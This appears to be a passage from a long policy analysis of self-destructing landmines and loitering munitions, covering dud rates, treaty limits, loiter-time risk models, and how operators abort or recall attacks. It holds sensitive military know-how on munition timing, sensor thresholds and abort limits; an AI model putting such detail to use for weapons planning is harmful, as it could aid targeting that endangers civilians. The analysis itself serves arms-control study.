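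Going by the Gator tests, about 10 of every 1,000 anti-personnel Gators that leave their dispensers would break on landing, and another 50 would land intact but never arm. The treaty's limits on failures would apply only to the remaining 940. An army could meet those limits and still leave the other 60 unexploded on the ground, compared with the one mine at most that the treaty allows to be live after 120 days.

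The M85's failure rate also falls if one counts only the bomblets that armed. The Norwegian result drops from 1.11% to about 0.1%, because just nine armed bomblets failed to explode. Advertisers of the M85 could quote a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06% on similar reasoning. This method makes much less difference in Lebanon, where about half the duds were fully armed and the rate among armed bomblets would still have been nearly 6%.

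Failure rates that leave out unarmed munitions can understate the danger, because some of these munitions can still arm. The Norwegian Army thought unarmed M85s were harmless and designed tests to prove it, handling duds as civilians might. According to Norwegian People's Aid's *Dangerous dud rate*, the tests showed the opposite, because rough handling could complete the interrupted arming sequence. This evidence applies only partly to mines. A jolt can move the metal slide that arms an M85, whereas an electronic mine whose battery never started has no current to fire its detonator. But nobody can tell which kind of failure a mine has suffered by looking at it.

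Deminers also have to deal with mines that have deactivated as designed. Article 10 of the CCW's Amended Protocol II, reprinted in National Academies Press' *Ottawa Convention and Amended Protocol II of the Convention on Conventional Weapons*, requires parties to clear, remove, destroy or properly guard minefields without delay once active hostilities end, and makes no exception for mines that have expired. American disposal teams wait 22 days, one and a half times the Gator mine's longest timer setting, before they approach one, and then normally blow it up where it lies.

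Self-destruct devices can make the remaining duds harder to clear. Deminers can often make an older bomblet safe by pushing its slide back in. The M85's lock prevents this, and its self-destruct device gives deminers a second firing mechanism to deal with.

### Timed mines in Ukraine

Russia's war in Ukraine has brought newer timed mines into use, but there are no failure figures comparable with those from Lebanon. Ukrainian bomb-disposal teams reported the Russian POM-3 near Kharkiv in March 2022. Rockets scatter this mine, which stands upright on the ground, senses footsteps through the soil and throws up a warhead that bursts in the air. It also has a self-destruct timer. A deminer cannot safely walk up to a POM-3 to check whether the timer has worked, because their footsteps may set it off.

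The PFM-1S is a small plastic "petal" mine that should destroy itself within about 40 hours. The older PFM-1 looks almost the same but has no self-destruct device, so a petal mine found a month after an attack could be either a PFM-1S that failed or a PFM-1. Reports of unexploded POM-3s and PFM-1Ss show that some fail, but even a careful count of the mines deminers find can't give a failure rate, because neither army publishes how many it has scattered.

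Ukraine has also been accused of using petal mines. Human-rights investigators reported that rockets had scattered them over the city of Izium in 2022, while Russian forces held it, and that civilians had lost feet and legs. Ukraine was then, and formally still is, a member of the treaty that bans these mines.

### The argument over "non-persistent" mines

US administrations call a mine persistent if it stays lethal indefinitely, and non-persistent if it destroys or deactivates itself. The US government's *New United States Policy on Landmines* (2004) makes the fullest case for the distinction. It blames persistent mines for the humanitarian problem and describes timed ones as a military necessity because they let a smaller force hold off a larger one. It also says that self-destructing mines "have never failed to destroy themselves or become inert within a set time". That may be true of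 mines tested on the proving ground, but GAO had published the counts from Kuwait two years earlier.

The stronger part of the American case is that timers remove most of the danger before civilians return, which holds even if 1% or 10% of the mines fail. The 2004 policy also covered anti-vehicle mines, which the Mine Ban Treaty does not cover, and cited a report that these mines blocked up to 70% of Angola's roads. International Information Programs reported that the United States was confident enough in its technology to propose tightening the CCW's limit from one live mine in 1,000 to one in 10,000.

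The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines regardless of how long they last. Its members undertake "never under any circumstances" to use them, and it defines them as mines meant to be set off by a person's presence or contact. The only exceptions are for mines that states keep for training and research in mine clearance, or hand over for destruction. Members must also clear every mined area under their control within ten years, unless the other members grant more time. The 2004 policy called clearing "every last mine" costly and unnecessary.

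The Quaker lobby group FCNL objects that armed forces often use aircraft and artillery to scatter timed mines over unmarked ground, assuming the timers will make it safe. Civilians and aid workers then cannot know they are in a minefield. While active, a timed mine is also no better than an ordinary one at distinguishing a soldier from a farmer. Lowering the failure rate does not resolve this objection, and American arguments for timed mines mostly omit it because it concerns what happens after the battle. King and colleagues add that if a treaty allowed weapons below some failure rate, nobody could accurately check whether a state had met that limit. This problem applies to mines as well as bomblets.

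American policy has swung between these positions. In 1998 President Clinton ordered the military to develop alternatives so that it could stop using anti-personnel mines outside Korea by 2003. The Bush administration instead allowed self-destructing mines anywhere and indefinitely, and dropped the aim of joining a global ban, according to Human Rights Watch's *Q&A* (2004). In 2014 the Obama administration aligned its policy outside Korea with the treaty's key requirements and called membership its "ultimate goal", according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor. The Trump administration lifted the Korean limit in 2020. It also let a four-star regional commander authorise use, a decision that had belonged to the president, according to Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2020). The Department of Defense argued that withholding the weapon "irresponsibly risks American lives" when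 such safeguards were available.

According to the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, the Biden administration recommitted in 2022 to not developing, producing or acquiring anti-personnel mines. But in November 2024 it agreed to send Ukraine some of its existing mines, stressing that their batteries would run out. American newspapers reported in December 2025 that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cancelled the 2022 policy and ordered a new one.

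Five European states that border Russia or its ally Belarus have left the Mine Ban Treaty. The withdrawals of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February 2026. Ukraine announced in mid-2025 that it was suspending its membership, but the treaty has no provision for suspension, and a state that gives notice to withdraw during an armed conflict remains bound until the conflict ends.

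Lithuania gave notice in September 2024 that it was leaving the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Norwegian People's Aid later re-released the M85 study, and its *Notice of Re-release* rejects the claim that any manufacturer can achieve a 1% failure rate in combat.

The five states are still parties to the CCW's mine protocol, so its expiry rules are now the main treaty limit on their anti-personnel mines. Those rules don't apply to fenced and monitored minefields, so mines laid by hand along a guarded border could be exempt.

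## Loiter-time limits and the chance of a wrong target

The CCW requires scattered anti-personnel mines to destroy themselves within 30 days. Munitions that search from the air can search for between a few seconds and about nine hours, and for most of them gravity, battery life or fuel sets that limit rather than a treaty. How much a shorter search lowers the chance of attacking the wrong target depends heavily on where the munition searches and how well its sensors work.

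### From four seconds to nine hours

Sensor-fuzed submunitions, which a shell or bomb releases over an area to look for vehicles, have the shortest searches. *Munitions Employing Sensor-fuzed Submunitions* (Jenzen-Jones, 2021) examines five weapons that carry them, including the Swedish-French BONUS artillery shell, whose two submunitions each scan 32,000 square metres in less than four seconds. The search is this short because the submunition is falling. *155 BONUS* (2002), a presentation on the shell, shows the search starting at a height of 175 metres, and the submunition falls at 45 metres a second, so it reaches the ground after 3.9 seconds.

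The German SMArt 155 descends by parachute. According to *Quo Vadis after Cluster Munitions* (Wich, 2008), a presentation by a manager at one of the weapon's makers, the submunition starts searching at 150 metres, and its own radar triggers self-destruction at a certain height.

Loitering munitions search for far longer. Armada International's *Weapons That Watch and Wait* gives 15 to 45 minutes for small infantry-carried ones, one to three hours for a middle class, and 6 to 12 hours for the largest, which include the Harpy and Harop. Their American marketer, Palladyne AI, will make them with IAI for the US military, according to OECD's *Palladyne AI and IAI Partner to Produce AI-Enabled Loitering Munitions* (2026). Palladyne AI's *HAROP* advertises nine hours of endurance for searching an area, and the company's *HARPY* advertises missions of up to nine hours. IAI's *Mini HARPY Brochure*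 (2025) gives one hour for the smaller, electric Mini Harpy.

| Munition | Search time | What sets the limit | Source for the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BONUS submunition | Under 4 seconds | Height, plus a programmed timer | Jenzen-Jones |
| Skeet submunition (American) | Up to 8 seconds | Programmed timer, or height | Jenzen-Jones |
| SMArt 155 submunition | The descent from 150 metres | Height, with battery burn-out as back-up | Wich |
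| Infantry loitering munitions | 15 to 45 minutes | Usually battery | Armada International |
| Switchblade 600 | Over 40 minutes | Battery | Armada International |
| Mini Harpy | 1 hour | Battery | IAI |
| Harop | 9 hours | Fuel | Palladyne AI |
| Harpy | Up to 9 hours | Fuel | Palladyne AI |

Most endurance figures for loitering munitions come from manufacturers, and some include the flight to the area. Atherton says the Harpy can search for two and a half hours, much less than nine hours, possibly because he was describing an older version.

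A battery or fuel limit is also a by-product of the design and can change with it. According to Janes' *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition*, the Mini Harpy originally had an endurance of two hours and weighed 45 kg. The 2025 brochure lists one hour and 50 kg. Most changes probably increase endurance, because customers want more time. IAI's *HARPY NG Brochure* (2025) lists "extended loitering capability" among the newer Harpy's selling points. An army that relies on the battery to keep searches short will lose that protection when the battery improves, whereas a programmed timer keeps the chosen limit.

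### When the time runs out

Sensor-fuzed submunitions normally destroy themselves if they find no target. A Skeet explodes eight seconds after release, or about 15 metres above the ground. If it fails to explode, its battery runs out within minutes of landing. A BONUS submunition explodes on impact or when its timer expires.

Jenzen-Jones raises a question about these explosions that manufacturers seldom address. The warhead turns a metal dish into a slug that travels at more than two kilometres a second, and the BONUS slug can pierce armour from up to 200 metres away. If self-destruction fires the warhead in the normal way, the slug will hit whatever the warhead is pointing at. Self-destruction close to the ground limits how far the slug can travel but doesn't remove the problem.

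Some submunitions also fail to explode. Photographs show unexploded ones in Iraq in 2003 and in Yemen and Syria in 2015. An American air controller said the bomb that carries Skeets had a "zero dud rate", but Jenzen-Jones says evidence from real use contradicts this. Bomb-disposal specialists who had handled its duds judged them "orders of magnitude safer" than other submunitions, but armed groups can collect safer duds more easily and reuse the explosive. The Syrian group Jabhat al-Nusra published a video explaining how useful the duds were.

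Sources differ on what a flat battery does in the SMArt 155, which matters to anyone who finds one on the ground. Wich lists battery burn-out as a trigger for self-destruction, but Jenzen-Jones says it makes the submunition inert after self-destruction has failed.

Loitering munitions have more options when a mission is called off because they can fly elsewhere first. Some, such as Israel's Delilah, cannot be recovered, so they destroy themselves. A successful self-destruct high in the air scatters debris over a wide area but leaves no warhead on the ground.

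Another option is to dive into a spot that the crew chose before launch, such as an empty field or the sea. This leaves a crater, or an unexploded warhead of several kilograms if the fuze fails, though the crew knows where to look for it. The munition needs enough power in reserve to reach the spot, and someone may have entered the area since the crew chose it.

A few designs can return for recovery. According to *UVision Hero-120*, a reference page on an Israeli electric munition, the Hero-120 can fly back to its launch area and land by parachute if it has enough battery left. Armada International reports that the largest types may be valuable enough to justify recovery, usually by parachute. Recovery leaves no munition in the search area, but it brings a warhead down near the crew, so the fuze must reliably return to a safe state.

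Flying back also takes time away from the search. Suppose a munition with a one-hour battery flies at 100 km/h and searches an area 40 km away. It spends 24 minutes flying each way, which leaves 12 minutes for searching. A firm rule that unused munitions must return would therefore strictly limit loiter time.

A munition with none of these arrangements comes down wherever its power fails, with its warhead.

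### Calculating the risk

*Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis* (Jacques, 2002), a paper from the US Air Force's graduate school, gives the standard way to calculate how often a searching munition will attack the wrong thing. It defines a false target as anything that could fool the recognition software, such as a lorry about the size of a tank.

A munition sweeps a strip of ground as it flies. The area is the width that its sensor covers, multiplied by its speed and by the search time:

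area = width × speed × time

Now divide that area into a very large number of small patches, n. If false targets lie at random, the chance that a given patch contains one, and that the munition misidentifies it, is

density × misidentification rate × area ÷ n

where density is the number of false targets per square kilometre. The munition gets through the whole search without a wrong attack only if it gets through every patch, so the chances of getting through each patch multiply together. As the patches shrink, the product approaches exp(−density × area × misidentification rate), where exp means the number e, about 2.718, raised to that power. The chance of a wrong attack is whatever is left over:

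1 − exp(−density × area × misidentification rate)

In this example with invented numbers, a munition flies at 100 km/h, its sensor covers a strip 1 km wide, there is one false target per 100 square kilometres, and the munition misidentifies one in ten of the false targets it meets.

In two hours the munition sweeps 200 square kilometres and meets two false targets on average. It would misidentify an average of 0.2 false targets in that time, so the chance of a wrong attack is 1 − exp(−0.2), or about 18%. In half an hour it sweeps 50 square kilometres, and the chance falls to about 5%.

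An army that launches 20 of these munitions, each over different ground, should expect about 3.6 wrong hits with the two-hour limit and about 1.0 with the half-hour limit.

The benefit shrinks as munitions become less accurate. In the example, density times misidentification rate comes to 0.001 wrong attacks per square kilometre. That is the lowest rate for which Jacques plots results, and his range goes up to 0.1. The formula gives these chances of a wrong attack for the same munition:

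| Wrong attacks per square kilometre | Half-hour search | Two-hour search |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5% | 18% |
| 0.01 | 39% | 86% |
| 0.1 | 99% | Almost 100% |

Cutting the loiter time by three-quarters cuts the risk by almost three-quarters in the top row and by a little more than half in the middle row. In the bottom row it does nothing useful, because the munition attacks a wrong target within minutes either way. A time limit is therefore most effective on a munition that already makes few mistakes.

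Jacques stresses that the rate depends on the place as well as the sensor. A munition searching for a Scud missile launcher in the desert will encounter far fewer lookalikes than one searching for a command van near a motorway junction. A half-hour timer that could be adequate in the desert could therefore be nearly worthless near the junction.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the munition never finds a real target. A correct attack also ends the search, so the formula overstates the risk where real targets are common. It also assumes that the munition covers new ground every minute, but loitering munitions often circle over the same area. At 100 square kilometres an hour, a munition would cover a box of 20 square kilometres in 12 minutes and then start again. If it classifies the same parked lorry the same way each time, the risk from parked vehicles stops growing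 after the first circuit, at about 2% in the example. Cutting the time limit from two hours to half an hour would not reduce that part of the risk, but a smaller box would. Any further increase in risk comes mostly from vehicles that arrive later. Bode and Watts recommend that states control both how long these weapons operate and how large an area they cover, and the circling case supports doing both.

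False targets also cluster, since lorries travel in convoys and park in depots. Suppose that the false targets in the example come in convoys of ten, with the same average density. If the munition judges each lorry independently, it has a 65% chance of attacking something in any convoy it meets. Because it meets convoys rarely, the overall risk for a two-hour search falls from 18% to about 12%. The average conceals a large difference between flights that meet a convoy and flights that don't. Stopping the search before the munition reaches a town does much more good than stopping it over empty fields, and a timer can't tell the two apart. (Decoys that an enemy places deliberately are not random at all.)

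A search of a few seconds is less safe than the formula suggests, mainly because of clustering. Even at Jacques's highest rate, a BONUS submunition scanning 32,000 square metres would make a wrong attack about once in 300 searches. But artillery crews fire these shells where they believe there are vehicles, and civilian vehicles may be on the same road. Jenzen-Jones notes that the older types still in service have only a limited ability to tell military from civilian vehicles. The newer BONUS submunition measures an object's shape with a laser as well as its heat, and rejects anything too high, too low or too wide. This lowers the misidentification rate, which matters more over a crowded road than a one-second change in search time.

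Errors are also correlated between munitions. Jacques works through a case with three kinds of false target, which a munition misidentifies 5%, 10% and 20% of the time, in a mix that averages 10%. If one munition misidentifies an object, that object is more likely to be of a confusing kind, so the chance that a second munition also misidentifies it rises to 14.5%. The two munitions share no fault in this case, and identical software would raise the figure further.

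Shared errors don't change the expected number of wrong hits, but they change how those hits are distributed across operations. In the extreme case, all 20 munitions would fly over the same kind of ground and make the same decisions. Two-hour searches would still average 3.6 wrong hits, but 82% of operations would have none and 18% would have 20. A commander who has seen several operations without a wrong hit might reasonably, but very wrongly, conclude that the weapon is safe.

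Jacques suggests having munitions approach from different directions, which makes their errors less alike. He also tests a rule that a second munition must confirm a target before either attacks. If their errors were independent, confirmation in the two-hour example would reduce the chance of a wrong attack from 18% to about 2%, lower than with the half-hour limit. If their errors were as closely related as in his three-kinds case, the chance would be about 3%. But both munitions then attack, so a confirmed mistake puts two warheads on the wrong object.

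### How quickly the picture at launch goes out of date

This section has so far assumed that the density of false targets stays constant throughout the search. In a war it changes, because people flee, return and go to market. If a commander checks at dawn that an area contains no civilians, that information is good for the first half-hour but much poorer by the afternoon, when a Harpy with nine hours of endurance could still be searching.

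*Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* (Kish, Jacques and Pachter, 2005) extends the formula to let the density change during the flight. If the density starts at the example's 0.01 per square kilometre and rises by 0.01 every hour as traffic returns, the chance of a wrong attack is higher than it would be at a constant density. It rises from about 5% to 6% in a half-hour search and from about 18% to 33% in a two-hour search. Staleness makes the later minutes of a search riskier, and a time limit removes those minutes.

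According to Armada International, crews fire homing missiles where the enemy is already active, but may launch an autonomous loitering munition where enemy activity is only probable. Crews launching a loitering munition in those conditions have less information about the target area, and that information has more time to become outdated while the munition loiters.

The limit should run from the last time anyone looked at the area, because a munition that needs an hour to arrive begins its search with information at least an hour old, even if its timer starts only on arrival. The US directive on autonomous weapons ties attacks to the period the commander intended, which leaves the commander to judge how long the information will stay accurate. With a working link, an operator can update that information during the flight and call off the attack.

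### What the user gives up

Loitering munitions exist largely because radar crews learned to switch off their radars when a missile was coming. The Harpy could wait for the radar to come back on. If every Harpy had to deactivate after half an hour, a crew that knew this could keep its radar off for 31 minutes and then resume. The attacker would still gain something, because a radar that is off can't guide missiles, but a single munition with a long loiter time can keep a radar off for most of a day.

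Better sensors can reduce the time a munition needs to loiter. The Mini Harpy has a camera as well as a radar detector, and according to European Security & Defence it may be able to attack air defences even after they turn off their radars. Its manufacturer told Janes that it was meant for targets that "blink" for a few seconds at a time, but a munition still has to be overhead when they do.

Very short searches require the user to know where the targets are. American artillery fired 108 SADARM shells, each with two submunitions, in Iraq in 2003, and Jenzen-Jones cites 48 vehicles destroyed. By that count, at most 48 of the 216 submunitions, fewer than one in four, destroyed a vehicle.

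Kish and colleagues give an example that can be used to compare a shorter flight with a stricter sensor. It has one real target somewhere in the area and about 25 false ones. A looser sensor threshold accepts more real targets and more false ones. At the threshold that is best for hitting the real target, the munition attacks it 54% of the time and a false one 32% of the time.

If the designer tightens the sensor until wrong attacks fall to 20%, the munition still attacks the real target 48% of the time. By the same formulas, halving the flight and leaving the sensor alone would cut wrong attacks only to about 23%, but would also cut correct ones to about 31%, mainly because the munition never reaches half of the area. These numbers depend on an assumed sensor and a single target, but they suggest that an army wanting fewer wrong attacks should consider a stricter sensor before a shorter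 flight. Staleness is still a reason to prefer the shorter flight.

The paper also lets the sensor's threshold vary during the flight, in which case a time limit can do harm. If nothing caps wrong attacks, the best strategy for hitting the real target is to loosen the threshold as time runs out, until the munition treats every object it meets as a target. Kish and colleagues call this a "go for broke" tactic. It follows from treating an unused munition as worthless, as a crew does when it prefers a doubtful target to a wasted weapon. In their example, varying the threshold improves the chance of a correct attack by at most 3.4% over the best fixed setting. A designer who fixes the threshold for the whole flight therefore gives up very little and avoids the greater risk of a wrong attack in the last few minutes.

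An army might also respond to a short limit by launching more munitions. Four half-hour flights one after another sweep as much ground as one two-hour flight. In the original example, the four flights would produce about 0.20 wrong attacks on average, slightly more than the roughly 0.18 from the single flight, because each new munition brings another warhead. Shorter flights reduce wrong attacks only if the army searches less in total, or if someone checks the area again before each launch and cancels it when civilians have moved in.

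## Abort and recall by an operator

An abort works only if a series of short delays adds up to less than the time the munition has left before impact.

### The last moment for an abort

Suppose a munition has locked on to a lorry and started its dive, and a cyclist rides into the picture. Saving the cyclist takes five steps:

1. The operator notices the cyclist on the screen.
2. The operator decides that the attack should stop.
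3. The operator gives the abort command.
4. The command reaches the munition by radio, and its computer acts on it.
5. The munition turns far enough to miss.

Suppose, for illustration, that the first three steps take six seconds and the last two take three, though real times will vary with the crew and the weapon. The command must then leave the control unit at least three seconds before impact, and the cyclist must be visible at least nine seconds before impact. If the cyclist appears five seconds before impact, the operator cannot abort in time.

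*Switchblade 600 Block 2*, a product page from the American manufacturer AeroVironment, gives the munition's sprint speed as 185 km/h, or about 51 metres a second. At that speed, the munition is about 460 metres from the target nine seconds before impact and about 150 metres away three seconds before. A steep dive is probably faster, which would put the munition further from the target at both times.

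The time needed for the last step depends on the angle of the dive, because the munition has to curve upwards before it reaches the ground. At a constant speed, the latest moment to start the curve is

time before impact = (speed ÷ turning acceleration) × tan(dive angle ÷ 2)

A munition that flies at 51 metres a second and can turn at twice the acceleration of gravity (an assumed figure) must start to pull up at least 0.7 seconds before impact in a 30-degree dive and 2.6 seconds before impact in a vertical one. IAI advertises attack angles from shallow to vertical for the Mini Harpy. If the Mini Harpy turned as sharply as the munition in this example, a crew that chose a vertical attack would have nearly two seconds less to abort than in a 30-degree dive.

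The operator also sees the target more clearly as the time left to abort runs out. On a camera with a fixed 20-degree field of view and an image 640 pixels wide, a person half a metre across fills less than one pixel from two kilometres away, two pixels from 460 metres and about six from 150 metres. An operator might recognise a civilian only when it is too late to send the abort command. Better cameras allow recognition from further away, and manufacturers advertise high-resolution sensors that can turn and zoom. But zooming in narrows the view, so the operator may not see a cyclist approaching from the side. If the video arrives a second late, the munition is 51 metres closer to the target than it looks.

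Stopping an attack is therefore much easier before the dive. Bode and Watts list four points at which a Harop operator can exercise control. The operator chooses the search area, can change the flight path, inspects the target before authorising the attack, and can wave off the dive, which is the only one of the four that has to happen within seconds.

### What manufacturers claim

AeroVironment advertises a patented "wave-off and recommit" feature for its Switchblades. According to ASDNews' *AeroVironment Introduces Family of Loitering Missile Systems* (2020), a reprint of a company announcement, if non-combatants appear near the target, the operator can abort and later attack the same target or another one, several times if necessary.

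AeroVironment's *Switchblade 600* claims that operators can abort "at any time", while Defense Advancement's *AeroVironment Unveils New Loitering Missile System*, a trade report, puts the limit at "within seconds of impact". A limit of a few seconds is plausible, but "at any time" cannot be literally true, since a munition half a second from the ground has no room to turn. Both claims describe only what the munition can do after it receives a command, and leave out the time the operator needs to notice and decide, which was two-thirds of the total in the cyclist example.

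IAI similarly says in a release that Harop operators, who sit in a control shelter, can engage or abort in real time to avoid collateral damage. Janes quotes the company as saying that the Mini Harpy gives operators control "up to the last moment", including the ability to stop the attack at any stage. But IAI also offers a fully autonomous mode for the Mini Harpy, in which the abort feature may still work but is useful only if someone is watching.

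Independent writers confirm that such features are common. *Loitering Munitions*, a 2017 overview from the Center for the Study of the Drone at Bard College in New York State, reports that the US Army required a wave-off in its programme for a small infantry munition. Bode and Watts found that manufacturers or others had described an abort feature on most of the 24 munitions in their catalogue. The catalogue relies on material from manufacturers and defence ministries wherever possible, which makes this evidence weaker. The Army's requirement at least shows that a customer wanted the feature enough to specify it.

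None of these claims comes with a success rate. ASDNews' *AV Unveils Next Generation of Switchblade Loitering Munition* (2025), another company release, mentions "hundreds of combat engagements", but that figure does not show how often operators tried to abort or how many attempts came too late. A useful rate would also have to include the wrong attacks that nobody tried to stop, because a manufacturer could truthfully report that 99% of abort commands worked even if operators noticed only half of the mistakes.

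"Wave-off" can also mean two things. In AeroVironment's usage, the munition keeps flying and can attack again. The Center for the Study of the Drone describes a wave-off that lets the operator cancel the attack and "ditch the aircraft harmlessly". Whether ditching is harmless depends on where the aircraft comes down. A munition that stays in the air avoids that problem for a while, but its software may select the same wrong target again unless the operator can tell it to ignore that object.

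### Redirecting missiles and bringing munitions home

Controllers can redirect at least one large missile in flight, so the Center for the Study of the Drone's claim that traditional rockets, mortars and missiles cannot be waved off is too broad. NAVAIR's *Tomahawk*, a US Navy fact sheet, says that the Block IV version of this cruise missile has had a two-way satellite link since 2004. Controllers can switch it to any of 15 pre-programmed alternate targets or to any other satellite coordinates, and it can circle over an area while it waits.

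There is some test evidence that operators can redirect a missile in flight. According to Shephard Media's *Raytheon demonstrates Tomahawk re-targeting* (2015), a missile launched from the destroyer USS Gridley took a reconnaissance photograph and changed targets in mid-flight on command. The Navy took part, but the account comes from Raytheon, the manufacturer. The test was meant to show that controllers at several headquarters could redirect many missiles at once.

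The Navy presents redirection as a way to hit a different target, but controllers could presumably also use it to send a missile into the sea. Redirection suits mistakes discovered during a long flight, such as a report that refugees have moved into the target building. It is less suited to the earlier example of the cyclist. A missile of this kind could plausibly fly at 250 metres a second, which would take it more than two kilometres in the nine seconds in that example. A controller would also need live video of the target to see the problem.

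Crews can sometimes get a similar result with a short-range guided missile that cannot turn back. Some missiles home in on a laser spot that the crew keeps on the target. If the crew moves the spot to an empty field, the missile follows it and explodes there. The missile needs time to shift its path, and the distance it can shift grows with the square of that time:

distance = ½ × turning acceleration × time²

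At twice the acceleration of gravity, the missile can move its impact point by about 10 metres in one second, 40 metres in two and 90 metres in three. Ten metres may not protect a person beside the target from fragments. Diverting the missile also requires empty ground within reach, which a crew attacking a vehicle in a town may not have.

Sources disagree on how many loitering munitions an operator can recall. *Swarmed States* (Manson, 2022), a student policy paper from the College of William & Mary, says that on most autonomous loitering munitions the pilot may recall the drone or change its target after launch. The Center for the Study of the Drone says that loitering munitions, unlike other drones of similar size, are not meant to be recovered. Manson may be using "recall" loosely for any command that stops an attack. The Center's description fits most small munitions better, though Rafael's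 Spike Firefly, a small Israeli munition that hovers on propellers, can fly back to its operator and be reused.

A recall is less urgent than an abort, but it also has a deadline. In the earlier example of a munition with a one-hour battery and a 24-minute flight home, the recall order must arrive by minute 36. After that, the operator can still abort an attack but can no longer get the munition back.

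### Twenty dives and one operator

In a hypothetical attack, 20 munitions dive at the same moment on wrong targets, with 30 seconds to impact. One operator needs six seconds to review each munition and order an abort. Transmitting the command and manoeuvring the munition then takes three seconds, during which the operator can start on the next one.

Suppose an operator tries to abort 20 munitions that will hit in 30 seconds. The operator sends one command every six seconds, and each command stops one munition three seconds after it is sent. The first four commands take effect after 9, 15, 21 and 27 seconds. The operator sends the fifth at 30 seconds, just as the remaining 16 munitions hit.

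The number of munitions that one operator can stop is

(time to impact − transmission and manoeuvre time) ÷ review time

rounded down to a whole number. Here it is 27 ÷ 6 = 4.5, so four. The formula shows which improvements are worth making:

| Change to the example | Stopped | Hit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 16 |
| Transmission and manoeuvre take 1 second instead of 3 | 4 | 16 |
| Two operators, each responsible for ten munitions | 8 | 12 |
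| Each review takes 3 seconds instead of 6 | 9 | 11 |
| Impact comes after 60 seconds instead of 30 | 9 | 11 |
| Five operators, each responsible for four munitions | 20 | 0 |
| Dives start six seconds apart | 20 | 0 |

A faster radio would not save anyone in this case, because the operator is the limiting factor. Spacing out the dives works best for a single operator, but it removes much of the reason for launching so many munitions. European Security & Defence describes simultaneous strikes from several directions as a way to overwhelm air defences quickly.

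The same article describes the TRX, General Dynamics' concept for a robotic vehicle that could carry up to 50 Switchblades controlled by a few remote operators. According to the article, swarms are too complex for people to fly, so the munitions coordinate among themselves and a person decides whether to engage. If all 50 dived at once with the example's timings, five operators could stop only 20 of them.

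The example also assumes that every target is wrong. If only one is, an operator who reviews the munitions in random order and has time to stop four has a 20% chance of reaching the munition with the wrong target in time. Software could improve those odds by showing the most doubtful targets first, but only if it assigned low confidence to its mistakes. A munition that classified a bus as a rocket launcher with high confidence would be near the end of the queue.

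### One command for the whole group

A single command that aborts every attack removes the queue. If the operator finds a mistake in the first review and sends the command at six seconds, all 20 munitions turn away at nine seconds, with 21 seconds to spare. The operator could instead review four munitions in 24 seconds and still have three seconds left to send the command.

Aborting every munition after one makes a mistake helps most when the mistakes have a common cause. If all 20 munitions run the same software and are scanning similar farm vehicles, one mistake is good evidence that the rest are wrong too. If the mistakes are unrelated, the operator could stop 19 correct attacks to prevent one wrong one. During a battle, those 19 attacks may be protecting the operator's own side.

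Cost may also make an operator hesitate to abort. Bode and Watts put the price of a Switchblade 300 nearer $50,000 than the $6,000 that some reports gave. At $50,000 each, aborting 20 munitions that cannot attack again would waste about $1 million. Aborting costs less when munitions can re-attack, although they use up battery while the operator works out what went wrong.

The group command also has to reach every munition. If each of 20 munitions has a 95% chance of receiving it, the chance that all of them do is about 36% (0.95²⁰), and on average one misses the command and continues its mission. Sending the command twice raises the chance that all of them receive it to about 95% if failures of the two transmissions are independent, but jamming would often block both. A munition that has lost its link then follows its lost-link behaviour.

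A group abort creates a new risk because an enemy has much more reason to forge it than an abort for one munition. It would defeat the entire attack rather than save one target. The munition therefore has to check that each command is genuine and not a replayed recording of an old one. The 2025 ASDNews release advertises encrypted data links on the new Switchblades, which should make forgery harder. An army that doubts its encryption may prefer not to have a group abort, leaving the operator unable to stop all sixteen munitions with one command.

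A group abort also sends 20 armed aircraft into the same airspace at once, where they could collide. Designers need to give them different escape heights or headings and enough separate places to come down.

Another solution is to require a person to approve each strike. If the operator falls behind, munitions without approval don't strike, whereas with an abort function they strike unless the operator stops them in time. The Switchblade appears to require approval, since Defense Advancement reports that a person has to take part in arming it. But approval protects people only if the operator examines each target instead of accepting whatever the software suggests.

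### How much control operators really have

Bode and Watts's 2023 study concludes that the quality of operators' control over loitering munitions is uncertain, and that control over particular attacks may be "more nominal than meaningful". Their evidence is mainly published descriptions of the weapons and accounts of the wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. They say that these sources cannot show how crews use the weapons in combat.

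According to the study, an operator has control only if they can watch the video feed and understand the situation well enough to judge the target. That understanding is harder to gain with small munitions, because crews launch them from tubes, probably close to the fighting. An operator under mortar fire can concentrate less on a screen than one in a shelter many kilometres away.

Another problem is automation bias, the tendency of people who supervise automated systems to accept their suggestions without enough scrutiny. Bode and Watts, drawing on their earlier study of air-defence systems, point to the American Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in the 2003 Iraq War, killing three airmen. The comparison has limits, since air-defence crews often have very little time to react to an approaching object, whereas a loitering munition can circle while its operator thinks.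 The Center for the Study of the Drone counts the ability to follow a target for a long time before striking as an advantage of loitering munitions.

The Center's argument seems right for one munition with a good camera and an attentive operator. It is much weaker for a group of munitions or in the last seconds of a dive, when the operator has about as little time as a Patriot crew.

Automation bias can also develop in careful operators. Suppose that a munition's software is right in 990 of 1,000 attacks, and that an operator aborts nine of the ten mistaken attacks and one in 20 of the correct ones. That operator would abort about 59 attacks, of which about 50 were correct. Crews who later learned that most of their aborts had been unnecessary would probably abort less often, and would then miss more mistakes. Better software could make this worse, because as mistakes become rarer, a larger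 share of aborts are unnecessary.

Bode and Watts argue that automation can leave operators with less to do but make the remaining task more complex, because they need to understand what the system is likely to do and where it fails. They quote an AeroVironment executive who said in 2020 that the operator of a Switchblade does not fly the aircraft but indicates what to look at, and the onboard computer keeps it on the target. This frees the operator to watch for civilians, but it also means that the attack continues if the operator does nothing.

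At least eight of the 24 munitions in the catalogue appear to have software that recognises targets or objects. The technology reporter David Hambling, whom the study also quotes, suggests that an operator may eventually only need to confirm a target the weapon has found, with a short burst of communication instead of continuous control. Such a link would be harder to jam. But an operator who receives no video after confirming the target cannot see the cyclist and has no reason to abort, even if the munition could still receive the command.

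According to the Center for the Study of the Drone, the US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started a programme in the 1990s for LOCAAS, a small autonomous munition that would hunt mobile missile launchers. The programme ended in the early 2000s after the Air Force decided that the weapon was too risky with so little human oversight. The decision reflects one air force's view of the risk at the time and does not measure how well operators perform.

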